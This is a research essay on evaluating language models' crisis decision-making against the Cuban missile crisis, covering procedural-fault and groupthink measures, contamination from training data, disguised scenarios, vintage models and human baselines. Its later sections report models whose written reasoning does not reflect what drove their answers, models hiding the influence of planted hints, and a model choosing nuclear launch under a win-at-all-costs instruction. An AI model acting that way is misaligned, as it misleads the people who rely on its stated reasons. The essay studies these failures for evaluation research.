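| Incomplete survey of options | The group discusses air strikes of several sizes and nothing else |
| Failure to examine the risks of the favoured course | Advisers back a blockade without asking what to do if a ship won't stop |
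| Failure to reconsider rejected options | The group rules out a trade on the first day and never returns to it |
| Poor search for information | Nobody asks whether the missiles are ready to fire |
| Biased use of information | Advisers accept reports that suit their plan and question the rest |
| Lack of contingency plans | Nobody prepares for Khrushchev to ignore the blockade |

Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, looked for these faults in American decisions during 19 crises between 1947 and 1973. Outside experts separately rated how each crisis had affected vital US interests and the level of international conflict. When the decisions had many faults, the crisis tended to turn out worse for the United States and was more likely to increase conflict.

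This is more useful to an evaluator than a complexity score, because each fault is one a careful adviser would want to avoid. But the correlation does not prove that bad procedure caused the bad outcomes, since a very difficult crisis might produce both. Outcome bias could also explain it, because historians who know that a decision failed may look harder for carelessness in how leaders made it.

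In *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered* (1989), David Welch, a political scientist then at Harvard, challenged the study's evidence, its findings and its criteria for good procedure. He reexamined the missile crisis, the best documented of the 19 cases, and concluded that most of the problems came from sources that new evidence had shown to be incomplete. That evidence included ExComm transcripts, which Welch and Blight had introduced to scholars in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis*.

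Herek, Janis and Huth (1989) defended their original work in the same issue of the journal. Their reply, *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*, dealt only with the case that Welch had reopened. Rescoring one crisis out of 19 would probably not remove the overall pattern. Welch's objection is more worrying for the other 18, because if the sources were incomplete for the best-documented crisis, they were probably worse for the rest.

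*The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making* (Schafer and Crichlow, 2002) later supported the general finding. Schafer and Crichlow coded 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993 and had 21 foreign policy experts rate the outcomes. The group's organisation and its handling of information were both related to the outcomes, while features of the situation mattered very little. That counts against the idea that the difficulty of a crisis fully explains the results. However, Schafer and Crichlow coded procedure from case studies, so their work is open to the same doubts about sources and hindsight.

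### Testing groupthink with cards

Janis is better known for the theory of groupthink. He wrote in *Group think* that groupthink occurs when members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop appraising the alternatives realistically. He built the theory by contrasting failures, such as the 1961 Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba, with successes, including the missile crisis, and he knew how each case had ended when he chose it. The theory became famous on rather little evidence. *Beyond Fiasco*, a critique, counted more than 700 citations of Janis's work in three and a half years, but *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) put the number of empirical studies in the tens.

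The most ambitious historical test that Esser reviews is a 1992 study by Philip Tetlock and four colleagues. They used a card-sorting method called a Q-sort. Each card carries a statement about how a group behaves, such as "members feel free to disagree". A reader takes one historian's account of a group and sorts the cards from least to most typical of the group as described there. Researchers then compare the result with the order they would expect for a perfect example of groupthink, or of a careful, "vigilant" group. *The Group Dynamics Q-Sort in Organizational Research* (Peterson, Owens and Martorana, 1999) introduced a later version for studying organisations, which has 100 cards.

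Tetlock's team sorted ten cases. Their results agreed with Janis on all seven that he had classified, including the missile crisis, which both judged vigilant. Of the other three, Chamberlain's appeasement of Germany looked like groupthink. President Ford's rescue of the crew of the *Mayaguez*, a ship that Cambodian forces had seized, did not, and neither did President Carter's attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. The Iran mission failed badly, which shows that a careful procedure can still lead to disaster.

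The team also found that faults in the group's structure and procedures led members to seek agreement, but the group's closeness, which Janis considered the most important condition, had little effect. Evidence for this effect of closeness from laboratory experiments is similarly weak.

The agreement with Janis is weaker evidence than it appears, because the cards describe what historians wrote, and some of those historians may have absorbed his view of the cases or judged the groups by their results. Sorting cards while listening to the tapes would be a more independent test.

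A good reason to score each decision point separately is that one score for a whole crisis can hide differences between decisions. In a 1989 reanalysis that Esser describes, Clark McCauley split the missile crisis into two decisions. He thought the group showed groupthink when it quickly agreed that it needed a tough military response, but not when it chose what form that response should take.

### How options survived in conversation

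The sociologist David Gibson used the recordings to study how ExComm's members took turns speaking and how they interrupted and ignored one another. According to Steyer and Laroche (2013), in *Book review*, Gibson began with more than twenty hours of tape for *Talk at the Brink* (2012) and selected the five that bear on three decisions. He made new transcripts of these using conversation analysis, the close study of how people organise their talk. He was especially interested in the stories the advisers told about what would happen if Kennedy chose each option.

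Gibson's first case is the choice of a blockade. Every option looked bad at the start. A blockade would leave the missiles in place, so the United States might have to attack them later, when they were ready to fire. In *Avoiding catastrophe* (2011), Gibson argues that Kennedy could choose the blockade only because this danger dropped out of the conversation. Speakers sometimes left it out, stopped short of saying it, or put it vaguely. At other times, someone interrupted them or nobody took up the point. By the end, the group could tell a story in which a blockade led to an acceptable outcome.

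The second decision was which ships to stop. It was difficult because the advisers had never settled how a blockade would remove missiles already in Cuba. They found reasons to let ships through, but did not consider what would follow if one of those ships carried missiles. A Soviet tanker, the *Bucharest*, reached the blockade line while they were still talking, and the Navy let it pass. Gibson (2012), in *Turn-Taking and Geopolitics in the Making of Decisions*, attributes this more to indecision than to caution, and says the group could not remain undecided once the ship arrived. In the codebook for restraint, the episode would count at least partly as delay.

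The third decision was how to answer Khrushchev's two offers. Most of the advisers wanted Kennedy to accept the first and ignore the demand about Turkey, but he doubted that this would work. They rarely confronted him, and no one reconciled their version with his. Gibson thinks the advisers were, in effect, working to exclude Kennedy from a decision he was about to make.

Janis praised ExComm for examining its options systematically, but Gibson found no systematic analysis. The group went over the same options again and again, often as if for the first time. Gibson also found that members changed their minds more freely than the usual division into hawks and doves suggests. On this reading, ExComm failed to examine the main risk of its favoured course. That failure is one of Janis's seven faults, yet he held up the crisis as a success.

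Gibson's evidence is closer to the event than anything the earlier researchers used, but his argument about the blockade has a weak point. Kennedy chose the blockade at the untaped meeting of 20 October, where someone may have raised the danger of a later attack. Silence on a tape is also hard to interpret, because people may leave something unsaid to avoid it or because everyone in the room already knows it.

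Minutes cannot reliably replace recordings. In *Minutes of History*, Gibson (2022) compared recordings of four National Security Council meetings with the written records and found that note-takers could leave out signs of internal disagreement. Scorers who work only from minutes might therefore see groupthink in a group that had argued fiercely.

### Applying the measures to a model

Integrative complexity is the easiest of these measures to apply to a model and probably the least informative. Written text tends to score higher than speech, and people score higher when they have time to plan. A model's prose would therefore have an advantage over ExComm's broken sentences, even if the thinking were equally good. Developers also train models on much writing that mentions several viewpoints and trade-offs, so a model can mention them without using them to reach a decision.

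Researchers can test for this by asking a model to rewrite one recommendation at levels 1, 3 and 5, as in the blockade passages above. If the score rises while the choice and the facts stay the same, the increase reflects style. Length is also a poor sign of thought. *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026) found that models generally wrote more when asked for a more complex answer, but sometimes included less information.

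The list of procedural faults is a better starting point, with some changes. A model given a fixed briefing packet cannot search for information, so researchers would have to drop the item on information search or let the model ask questions. They can score whether the model reconsiders rejected options only if the test has several stages. They should also avoid asking for a list of risks or a backup plan, because a model will usually supply whatever it is asked for.

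Groupthink hardly applies to a single model, which has no colleagues, but a user's prompt that favours one answer may affect a model much as a directive leader affects a group. In laboratory studies of human groups, Esser found fairly consistent evidence that directive leaders made groupthink more likely, and in several of those studies their groups also considered fewer solutions. In *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026), models analysed data under neutral prompts and under prompts that pushed for a particular result. The most capable models performed best under neutral prompts, but their performance also fell the most when prompts pushed for a result. A crisis study could give a model the same packet with and without a sentence saying that the president prefers an air strike, then compare the options it raises.

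A committee of several copies of a model would be a group, but not much like ExComm. A program would normally decide who speaks next, which would remove most of the interruptions and missed turns that Gibson studied. The copies would also have the same training, so they might agree without any pressure to conform.

Gibson's idea of suppression can still be useful with a single model, because a model can also leave out a danger. Before seeing any output, two historians could list the serious risks of each option that a reader could infer from the packet. Coders would then record which of those risks ExComm and the model each raised about the course they chose. For the blockade, the list would include having to attack missiles that had become operational in the meantime.

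A model might mention the risk that the missiles will become operational during a blockade, then ignore it when choosing. Researchers could test for this by changing the packet so that the missiles need months of further work instead of days. A model that was taking the risk into account should then become more willing to rely on a blockade. If its choices stayed the same, the risk was probably not affecting its decision.

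## Dealing with models that already know the ending

All of these measures depend on the model working out its answer from the briefing packet. For the Cuban missile crisis, it could draw on its training data, which almost certainly include ExComm transcripts, histories of the crisis and sixty years of commentary. Hindsight is a similar problem for historians and coders, but researchers can find people who have never studied a particular crisis, while it is close to impossible to find a leading model whose training data contain nothing about a famous one.

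### Three forms of contamination

A model may have memorised parts of the transcript. If it warns that the Navy might have to shoot at a ship that refuses to stop, it may only be repeating Bundy. Coders would then find that its options and arguments resemble ExComm's, but the resemblance would not be evidence of how it reasons.

Knowledge of the outcome causes a different error. A model that has learned that Kennedy chose a blockade, that the Soviets withdrew and that many historians praised him has a reason nobody had in October 1962 to recommend a blockade. That would make it look more like Kennedy and less like the advisers who wanted air strikes. It might also underestimate the danger, because it has learned that the crisis ended without nuclear war.

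The strategic literature is the hardest to deal with, because it affects a model's answers even in an invented crisis. Scholars developed some of their ideas about signals and escalation by studying the 1962 crisis, so a model that applies those ideas may seem wiser than ExComm when it is using lessons people learned from ExComm. Kennedy's advisers knew part of this literature too. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* came out in 1960, and McNaughton mentioned Schelling's games during the crisis. Only the later work, such as Kahn's escalation ladder of 1965, gives a model an unfair advantage.

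| Form | Effect on the comparison | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of the words | Options and arguments look like ExComm's | Ask the model to continue a passage |
| Knowledge of the outcome | The choice moves towards Kennedy's, and the risks may look smaller | Ask it to name and date the disguised case, then say what happened next |
| Absorbed literature | Reasoning contains lessons drawn after the event | Count ideas and terms from after 1962; compare with a model trained on earlier text |

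### Testing for memory

To test whether a model has memorized a transcript's wording, a researcher can give it the first half of a speaking turn and ask for the rest. The turn should continue in an unexpected way, because a model can complete a predictable one without having memorized it.

Mistakes in the published transcripts can help show whether a model has learned from them. If a model completes McNamara's line about calling up air squadrons with the 1997 book's error, "call off these air strikes", it almost certainly learned the line from the book or from something that quoted it. The researcher should also test the model on recordings that nobody had transcribed when its training ended, such as some of Johnson's calls, to measure how often it guesses the next words correctly without having seen them.

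Some researchers instead use a membership score to estimate whether a text was in a model's training data. The usual score is based on the words the model predicted least well, and the text counts as familiar if even those were fairly predictable. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) tested this on statements and minutes from the US central bank's interest-rate committee. The scores sorted the documents by period and type rather than by whether the model had seen them. A direct search worked better for OLMo-2, whose training text is open to inspection. The committee's documents in that text stopped in November 2022, a year before the model's stated cutoff. Researchers could search the same kind of open collection for sentences from ExComm.

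To test whether a model knows the outcome, the researcher gives it the disguised packet and asks which event the packet describes, when it happened and what came next. These questions belong in separate runs from the decision task, since asking "which crisis is this?" can prompt the model to look for a historical match.

The models' answers should be compared with a stronger baseline than chance. Arunkumar and his colleagues gave models a date and asked whether the American economy had grown by more than 2% in that quarter. They scored the answers on a scale where random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Models trained on text that ended too early to include most of the answers still scored up to 0.64, because they had learned which kinds of periods tend to have strong growth. On a similar question about interest rates, a model that could not know the answers scored 0.79.

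In a crisis test, a model that always guesses "no nuclear war followed" will be right every time. Researchers should ask about details that a good guesser would miss, such as Kennedy's secret assurance that US missiles would be removed from Turkey, and put the same questions to people or models that cannot know the answer.

#### What a failed test leaves open

If a model fails to name the crisis in any of 20 runs, the true rate of recognition for that prompt could still be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A different prompt might get the model to name the crisis more often. For this reason, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) argue in *The Memorization Problem* that evidence of memory is only a lower bound on what a model has stored. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) supports this argument, as it found that a model's internal states gave better estimates of economic and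 financial figures than its written answers did.

A positive result on a recognition test also has limits, since a model may recognise a case without relying on what it knows. The effect on decisions can be measured directly by comparing models that have seen the outcomes with models that have not, but this takes many cases. *DatedGPT* (2026) found a clear advantage for models that had seen the outcomes when it tested them on 61,000 news headlines about companies. Arunkumar and colleagues had only 50 quarters of economic data, so they could reliably detect only forecast improvements of about 9% or more, and the differences they found were a few per cent. A study of crises may have ten cases, so a researcher will usually learn more from recognition tests than from comparing success rates.

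### Telling a model to forget

The simplest remedy is an instruction such as "use only what was known on 27 October 1962", but it doesn't work well. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 forecasting questions, of which 201 were resolved before any model's training cutoff and 276 after every model's cutoff. The researchers told the models to use nothing from after 1 January 2023. If the models had obeyed, they would have done about equally well on both sets, but the instruction closed only 48% of the performance gap between them.

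The instruction worked worst on politics and geopolitics, the most relevant category here, where it closed 33% of the gap, compared with 91% on business questions. This may be because so many people write about elections and wars. Models trained to reason at length had larger gaps than the others, even though about 99% of their written reasoning contained no reference to later events. A researcher therefore can't rule out that a model used its knowledge of the outcome just because its reasoning doesn't mention Khrushchev's withdrawal.

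To check whether the later questions were simply harder, Li and colleagues used questions from the last months of 2024, which fell inside DeepSeek-V3.2's training period but after GPT-5.1's. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, so lower is better. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although the two did about equally well on questions whose answers neither could have known. This is good evidence that memory caused much of the gap.

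The result is even starker for economic forecasts. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether growth in a given quarter had passed 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% for later quarters covered by its training data, but only 40% for quarters after that data ended.

*Fake Date Tests* (2026) exposed the same failure by giving models identical economic statistics under true and false dates. With figures from November 2008, during the financial crisis, every model gave lower forecasts under the true date. A researcher could apply the same test to a disguised crisis packet by dating it October 1962 in some runs and another month in others. If the model's recommendations changed with the date, it would be using information that was not in the packet.

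### Disguising the case

Changing the names hides a case well when little else identifies it. In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replaced the codes and dates of Chinese shares and gave models only price and trading figures. They then asked ten leading models to identify the original shares and dates. Even with five guesses at the share and seven trading days' leeway on the date, no model got both right more than 1.5% of the time.

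Text is much harder to disguise than a table of share prices. Lopez-Lira and his colleagues masked the names, numbers, places and dates in transcripts of calls between companies and investors. From one masked transcript, GPT-4o correctly identified the furniture maker Ethan Allen, the quarter and the year. It also identified every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. ExComm's discussions are similar to these calls, and the missile crisis is at least as well known as Apple, so masking the transcripts probably won't stop a model from recognizing it.

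A model can sometimes recognise a case from a single feature, even when the names have been changed. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) described five scientific disputes to a model, three from history and two invented, and asked which of two rival ideas reinterpreted the existing evidence. The model was right 87% of the time with the real names and 48% of the time, no better than chance, with neutral ones. But even with neutral names, it got Einstein's relativity right every time, because the formula is recognisable whatever the symbols are called.

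The model could not have memorized the two invented disputes, yet its accuracy on them fell from 83% to 25% when the names changed. Some of the overall fall must therefore have come from losing useful information rather than access to memorized material.

The missile crisis can be recognized without names, just as Einstein can be recognized from his formula. A superpower finds a rival's nuclear missiles on an island near its coast, has missiles of its own on the rival's border, and receives two letters in two days with different terms. Calling the island Norland would not disguise these events. Removing the border missiles or the second letter might, but then the model would face a different decision from Kennedy's.

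#### What disguise costs

Disguising names and numbers can keep a model from recalling what happened, but it also removes information the model uses to interpret the text. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, tested a model on company calls made after its training data ended, so it could not have known what followed. It still predicted cuts in credit ratings better from the original text than from disguised versions. About 41% of the loss arose because the model no longer used the same evidence, and the other 59% because it read the same passage differently. The meaning of a plan to lay off 10,000 people, for example, depends on whether the company is a failing retailer or a rich technology firm.

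Wu and colleagues recovered more of the lost accuracy by restoring numbers, or the names of people and companies, than by restoring places. If the same holds for crises, changing the island's location would reduce accuracy less than hiding how many missiles it has or who leads the other side. Blank labels are a poor substitute for names. In *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026), one model concluded that the euro had fallen against the dollar, when it had risen, after researchers replaced sums of money with a placeholder. Invented names with a short description of each country would be safer.

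Names can also distract a model. *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023) reports that hiding company names unexpectedly improved GPT-3.5's trading signals for the years it had trained on. The study attributes this to general knowledge about a company interfering with the model's reading of the headline, which outweighed any help from knowing the future. Similarly, a model that recognises Kennedy might rely on his reputation and pay less attention to the packet.

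Disguising some political events may matter less than these results suggest. *SocietyBench* (2026) hid the names and dates in five recent events, including a conflict between the United States and Iran. Restoring them raised the models' scores on questions about what happened next by only one point on average. This is encouraging, but it may not hold for crises that have had sixty years of commentary.

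*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) replaced country names with colours and found that most models were about as inconsistent as before. The test measured how much a model's answers varied, so it does not show whether replacing the names would stop a model from recalling a real crisis.

### Changing the decisive facts

*War and Peace (WarAgent)* (2023) simulated the two world wars with new country names and slightly altered facts so that models would not simply replay history. A stronger version of this method changes a fact on which the decision depends. For example, if the missiles in the Cuban missile crisis were instead on a peninsula that the rival could supply by land, a naval blockade would stop very little, and a model that still recommended one would probably be following the story of 1962.

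The researcher would run both versions many times. If a model chose a blockade in 70 of 100 runs with the original island and 65 of 100 with the peninsula, the geography would be having little effect on its choice. A fall from 70 to 10 would show that the change mattered, but the original 70 could still have relied on memory, because the model might use the remembered answer whenever it fits the facts. Two or three specialists should also confirm that a blockade is a bad choice in the peninsula version, since it could still be sensible for a reason the researcher missed.

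Financial research offers some support for the method. Lopez-Lira and his colleagues cite an earlier study in which changing the figures in companies' accounts reduced the accuracy of models' predictions to chance. This suggests that the models had been recalling results instead of analysing the accounts.

The human baseline applies only to the packet with the original facts, because Kennedy and ExComm never faced a crisis over a peninsula. The altered packet serves as a check on the model.

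### Obscure and newly released records

Using a little-known crisis avoids some of these problems. GPT-4o recalled the share prices of prominent companies better than those of others, and models have probably also memorised less about minor crises. But *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) notes that larger models memorise more world knowledge, so a model may recognise a case that its smaller predecessor did not. The recognition tests therefore need repeating for every new model.

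Newly released records solve only part of the problem. If an archive opens a tape from 1970 next month, today's models cannot have memorised its words, but they may still know how the crisis ended. *OracleProto* (2026) also warns that a published cutoff does not guarantee that a model knows nothing later. Researchers should use records released well after the cutoff and turn off web search.

The best cases to use are probably decisions that historians have hardly written about, recorded on tapes that nobody has transcribed, such as many of Johnson's calls. However, somebody has to spend weeks transcribing them, and many of the calls concern matters far less dangerous than nuclear war.

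### Inventing a crisis

An invented crisis has no transcript or ending for a model to remember, but it also has no human baseline unless people play it, as officials did in the games Pauly studied.

Researchers who invent a crisis still have to decide how much real history to keep, and Payne kept a great deal. One of his two states has a young, Harvard-educated president who has suffered early setbacks abroad. The other has an unpredictable premier who rose from humble origins and likes dramatic gestures. The states' arsenals, 1,944 warheads against 347, are loosely based on those of about 1958 to 1962. Anyone who has read about Kennedy and Khrushchev would quickly recognise the two leaders.

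In an appendix, Payne defends the scenario's resemblance to the Cold War. He argues that a recognisable setting lets models use what they have learned about strategy, and that a wholly unfamiliar world would test something less relevant to policy. Each model played both sides in much the same style, so the models do not seem to have been acting out an American or a Soviet part. Three models given the same profiles also behaved very differently from one another. If the Cold War cues had determined their behaviour, he would have expected all three to manage the crisis carefully and stop short of nuclear use.

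These arguments show that the resemblance did not dictate the models' behaviour, but it could still have had an effect. All three models received the profiles, which could have made them all somewhat bolder or more cautious while preserving the differences between them. Running the same scenarios with plainer leader profiles would help to settle this. Payne gained detailed characters and a setting that strategists understand, but a reader cannot tell how much of a model's play came from reasoning about the game and how much from associations with Kennedy and Khrushchev.

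For the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, Jensen and colleagues had two specialists take situations from scholarship and from datasets of past crises, then generalise each one until it no longer described a particular case. The scenarios refer to "Actor A" and sometimes "Actor B" and leave out present-day alliances, so the researchers could put different countries into the same situation.

Generalising the scenarios makes it hard for a model to recall one famous ending, and it lets researchers write far more scenarios than a historian could write packets. But nobody in history faced exactly the choice a generalised scenario describes, so there is no recorded discussion to compare with the model's answer. Using real country names also partly undoes the generalising, since a model has read a good deal about how North Korea or France behaves. And because the situations come from the strategic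 literature, a model that has read the same literature may recognise the type of problem even when it can't name a case.

### Models trained only on older text

Another approach is to use a model that could not have read about the crisis. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue in *History LLMs* that no prompt can fully remove hindsight from a modern model, so they trained the Ranke-4B family of models from scratch on text from before fixed dates. daily.dev lists five cutoff dates, from 1913 to 1946. Others have built similar "vintage" models. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe TypewriterLM in *A Language Model from 1913*, and Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe the largest vintage model they knew of in *Introducing talkie*.

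| Model | Parameters | Text ends | Leaks and limits | Crises it could face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | Has leaked the founding of Czechoslovakia (1918) and the US Civil Rights Act (1964) | July 1914 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 or 1946 | Small for a modern model | July 1914, Munich in 1938, Berlin in 1948, Korea in 1950 |
| talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 1930 | Some details of the Second World War, the UN and the division of Germany | Manchuria in 1931; Munich is doubtful because of the leaks |
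| StoriesLM | 110 million | Each year from 1900 to 1963 | Built to analyse text, not to write advice | Cuba in 1962, in principle |
| ChronoGPT | 1.55 billion | Each year from 1999 to 2024 | Small for a modern model | Crises since 2000, for which most records are still closed |

The models' training cutoffs don't match the crises with the best archives. A model trained on text up to 1913 suits July 1914, but that crisis left few records of discussion. The same model can't sensibly be tested on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, because its training text contains nothing about nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union or aircraft that could photograph Cuba. The 1946 version of Ranke-4B was at least trained on text about Hiroshima, but it would need a long briefing on hydrogen bombs, NATO and Castro, and a modern historian would have to choose what the briefing included. A cutoff slightly too late also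 ruins the test. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) introduces Polish models trained on text from before 1918, which could include more than three years of writing about the First World War.

Leaks happen because old text is often stored with newer text. A scanned book may have a modern introduction, and a library may file every volume of a journal under the year it began. Luo and his colleagues traced TypewriterLM's knowledge of the 1964 act to that kind of filing error. Vintage models also need further training to answer questions, and modern models often help with it. talkie-1930's developers had Claude models judge its replies and hold practice conversations with it, and they accept that this shapes its behaviour. Luo and his colleagues were stricter, allowing only answers made from words in the old documents and a short list of common words such as "the".

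In these tests, no vintage model correctly explained and dated more than 0.1% of the events after its cutoff. This result makes the weakest models look better than they are, because they also recall few events from before their cutoffs. One model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 leaked nothing, but it couldn't recall any earlier events either. TypewriterLM recalled 6% of the events before its cutoff, and talkie-1930 recalled about 35%.

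Vintage models are also far less capable than the systems that governments might use. On easy school science questions, TypewriterLM got 43% right and talkie-1930 got 56%, compared with 77% for Qwen3-4B, a modern model smaller than either. They even know less about the past. In *Chronologic* (2026), talkie-1930 scored at most 23% on knowledge of earlier periods, while Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98%, although talkie-1930 did better on a measure of how authentically human its writing was. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that GPT-1914, an older and much smaller model, reproduced the style of its period well but was less coherent than GPT-4o.

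If TypewriterLM gave poor advice on July 1914, we could infer almost nothing about how a leading model reasons. TypewriterLM's training text creates another mismatch. Nearly all of it comes from books in Harvard's library, so it reflects what educated English speakers were reading rather than what ministers in Vienna or St Petersburg believed.

These models are more useful as a control. Levine and colleagues built a "modern twin" of talkie-1930 with the same design and amount of computation, but trained it on text from the web. A researcher could make a twin of a 1913 model and give both the same packet on July 1914. If the twin's answers showed much more concern about a general war, its later training text would be the likely reason, though the two models would also differ in their style of English and in the number of scanning errors in their training text. A leading model has memorised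 far more than the twin, so the difference between the twin and the 1913 model would probably understate the effect of hindsight on the leading model's advice.

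## Comparing one history with many model runs

Even if a model does not recognise a crisis, it can still be a poor match for the leaders who faced it, because its job, information or goal may differ from theirs. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models, calls for evaluators to state any important differences between the AI test and the human baseline test. A study based on archives would have many to report, and the table gives the main ones for the missile crisis.

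| Condition | ExComm in October 1962 | How a model test can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Advisers spoke for their departments and one president decided | The model may be an analyst, an adviser or the president |
| Information | News arrived in pieces over many hours | The model reads one complete packet |
| Time pressure | Tired people worked while the missiles became operational | A deadline is only a sentence in the prompt |
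| Objective | Members weighed several aims, including removing the missiles, avoiding war and protecting Berlin | The prompt may state a single aim |
| Form of answer | Anyone could suggest anything | The model may have to pick from a menu |

A model's advice can depend heavily on which country it is advising. When Jensen and colleagues changed only the country, the average share of answers choosing a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 10% for the United States to 31% for North Korea. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of 400 scenarios by the same group, reported a different pattern, in which models often recommended milder action for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. A researcher who renames the United States to stop a model recalling the 1962 Cuban missile crisis may therefore also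 change its advice, in a direction that is hard to predict.

The objective given to a model can be enough to determine the result. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, told models that their leadership "expects you to WIN" a contest in which a nuclear launch guaranteed victory and the opponent could not retaliate. GPT-5.2 launched in all 30 English runs of a version in which its side was already far ahead. Kennedy's advisers had no such instruction and faced an opponent that could retaliate, so that launch rate can't be compared with their restraint.

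A fixed menu of options makes answers easy to count, but it leaves out much of what ExComm discussed. The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark has five escalation options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force. Like the dispute data it draws on, this menu would probably not distinguish a blockade from an air strike, and it has no obvious option for a secret offer about Turkey.

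Jensen's team checked its fixed answer options by adding "None of the above" to a sample of prompts. Models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation and 14 of 24 on arms control. All 14 of those arms control answers proposed conditional cooperation. Across all topics, the models proposed 40 alternatives, which two reviewers compared with the original options. For 28 of them, at least one reviewer thought the closest option was the one the model usually chose. The fixed options therefore probably did not distort the benchmark badly. But the 1962 crisis ended with a conditional offer, so a study of ExComm should let models answer freely and have coders label the answers afterwards.

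### Whose reasoning is the baseline?

*Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) advises researchers to specify which people serve as the reference. In a study of ExComm, the reference could be one adviser, the whole group or the president. A model that recommended an air strike on 16 October would have matched both Kennedy and most of his advisers, but four days later the same advice would have matched the Joint Chiefs and not the president. On 27 October, a model that recommended accepting Khrushchev's first offer and ignoring the demand about Turkey would have agreed with most of the advisers but not with Kennedy.

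The president is the natural baseline for the final choice, because only he could make it. The group is a better baseline for generating options, since its members built on one another's suggestions. An individual adviser makes sense as the baseline when the model plays that adviser's role. For example, researchers should compare a model playing the Air Force chief with LeMay, not McNamara.

Researchers might also treat 100 runs of a model as a committee of 100 and compare its divisions with ExComm's. But runs of one model can vary far less than people do. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave eight fairly small models a survey about affordable housing that 843 Americans had taken. They mainly measured how much more homeowners turned against a project near their homes than renters did. Qwen 2.5 14B came closest to the human result, but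 within a typical group of respondents its answers had only about a tenth of the variance of people's. Larger models may vary more, but a model could still get ExComm's average view right and miss most of its disagreement.

### Reasons on paper and reasons in a room

ExComm's members spoke to persuade one another, so an argument could change the decision even if it was not the speaker's real reason for holding a view. A model's rationale is usually written in full, without interruption or reply. Coders can list the considerations in both, but they should be careful about how they interpret omissions. An adviser may have left out a danger because a colleague had just mentioned it, but that can't explain an omission by a model working alone.

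Asking for a rationale can also change the choice. Cai and colleagues had three models answer the same questions with and without explaining themselves first, and between 21% and 35% of the answers differed. Some would have differed anyway, because the models' answers were partly random. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most models' choices under risk closer to those of a perfectly rational economic agent. But more than half of the reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, hardly changed. A crisis study should therefore include some runs in which the model gives only its decision.

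#### Does the stated reasoning drive the answer?

Researchers call a model's stated reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), an early study of models in war games, printed the models' reasons with a warning that they probably did not show why the models had made their choices. Later experiments have produced more mixed evidence on whether stated reasoning is faithful.

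One common test is to plant a hint and check whether the model acknowledges using it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, individual models acknowledged it between 40% and 90% of the time. The overall rate was 54% for hints that exploited a model's tendency to agree with the user. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 88% of the reasoning traces, which models write before answering, but in only 29% of the answers. If a crisis prompt mentions that the president prefers an air strike, coders who read only the model's final advice could easily miss that remark's effect.

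Task difficulty also affects how well a model's written reasoning reflects the way it reached its answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small programs to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity while it was still writing. On questions that mostly required recall, these programs could often identify the answer near the start, although the text continued as if the model were undecided. On harder science questions, the written reasoning matched the internal activity much more closely, especially in DeepSeek-R1. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites other work that similarly found that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task. A model that recognises the missile crisis may not need to reason. It could recall the blockade and then write a deliberation that did not influence its choice.

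Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested whether a model's explanation of one decision helped other models predict what it would do in a similar case. Across 18 models, the explanations eliminated 11% to 37% of prediction errors. But 5% to 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 refused to steer a car away from four men and into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it steered away from the women and into the men.

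This method would work well for crises. Coders could read a model's reasons for a blockade, predict what it would choose if one fact in the packet changed, and then run the model on the changed packet. If reading the reasons does not improve their predictions, the coders should not treat those reasons as evidence of how the model decides.

The reasons people give for their choices are not a direct record of causes either. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly switched. McNamara's explanation of his own view may be no more accurate than a model's. The important difference is that a researcher can change a fact and run the model again, but can't do the same with McNamara.

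### Scoring a model against a single history

Suppose a model chooses a blockade in 60 of 100 runs of the Cuban missile crisis. Researchers can't tell whether 60% is too high or too low, because nobody knows how often Kennedy would have chosen a blockade if he had faced the same week 100 times. They can only check how well the model's percentages fit leaders' choices across many decision points.

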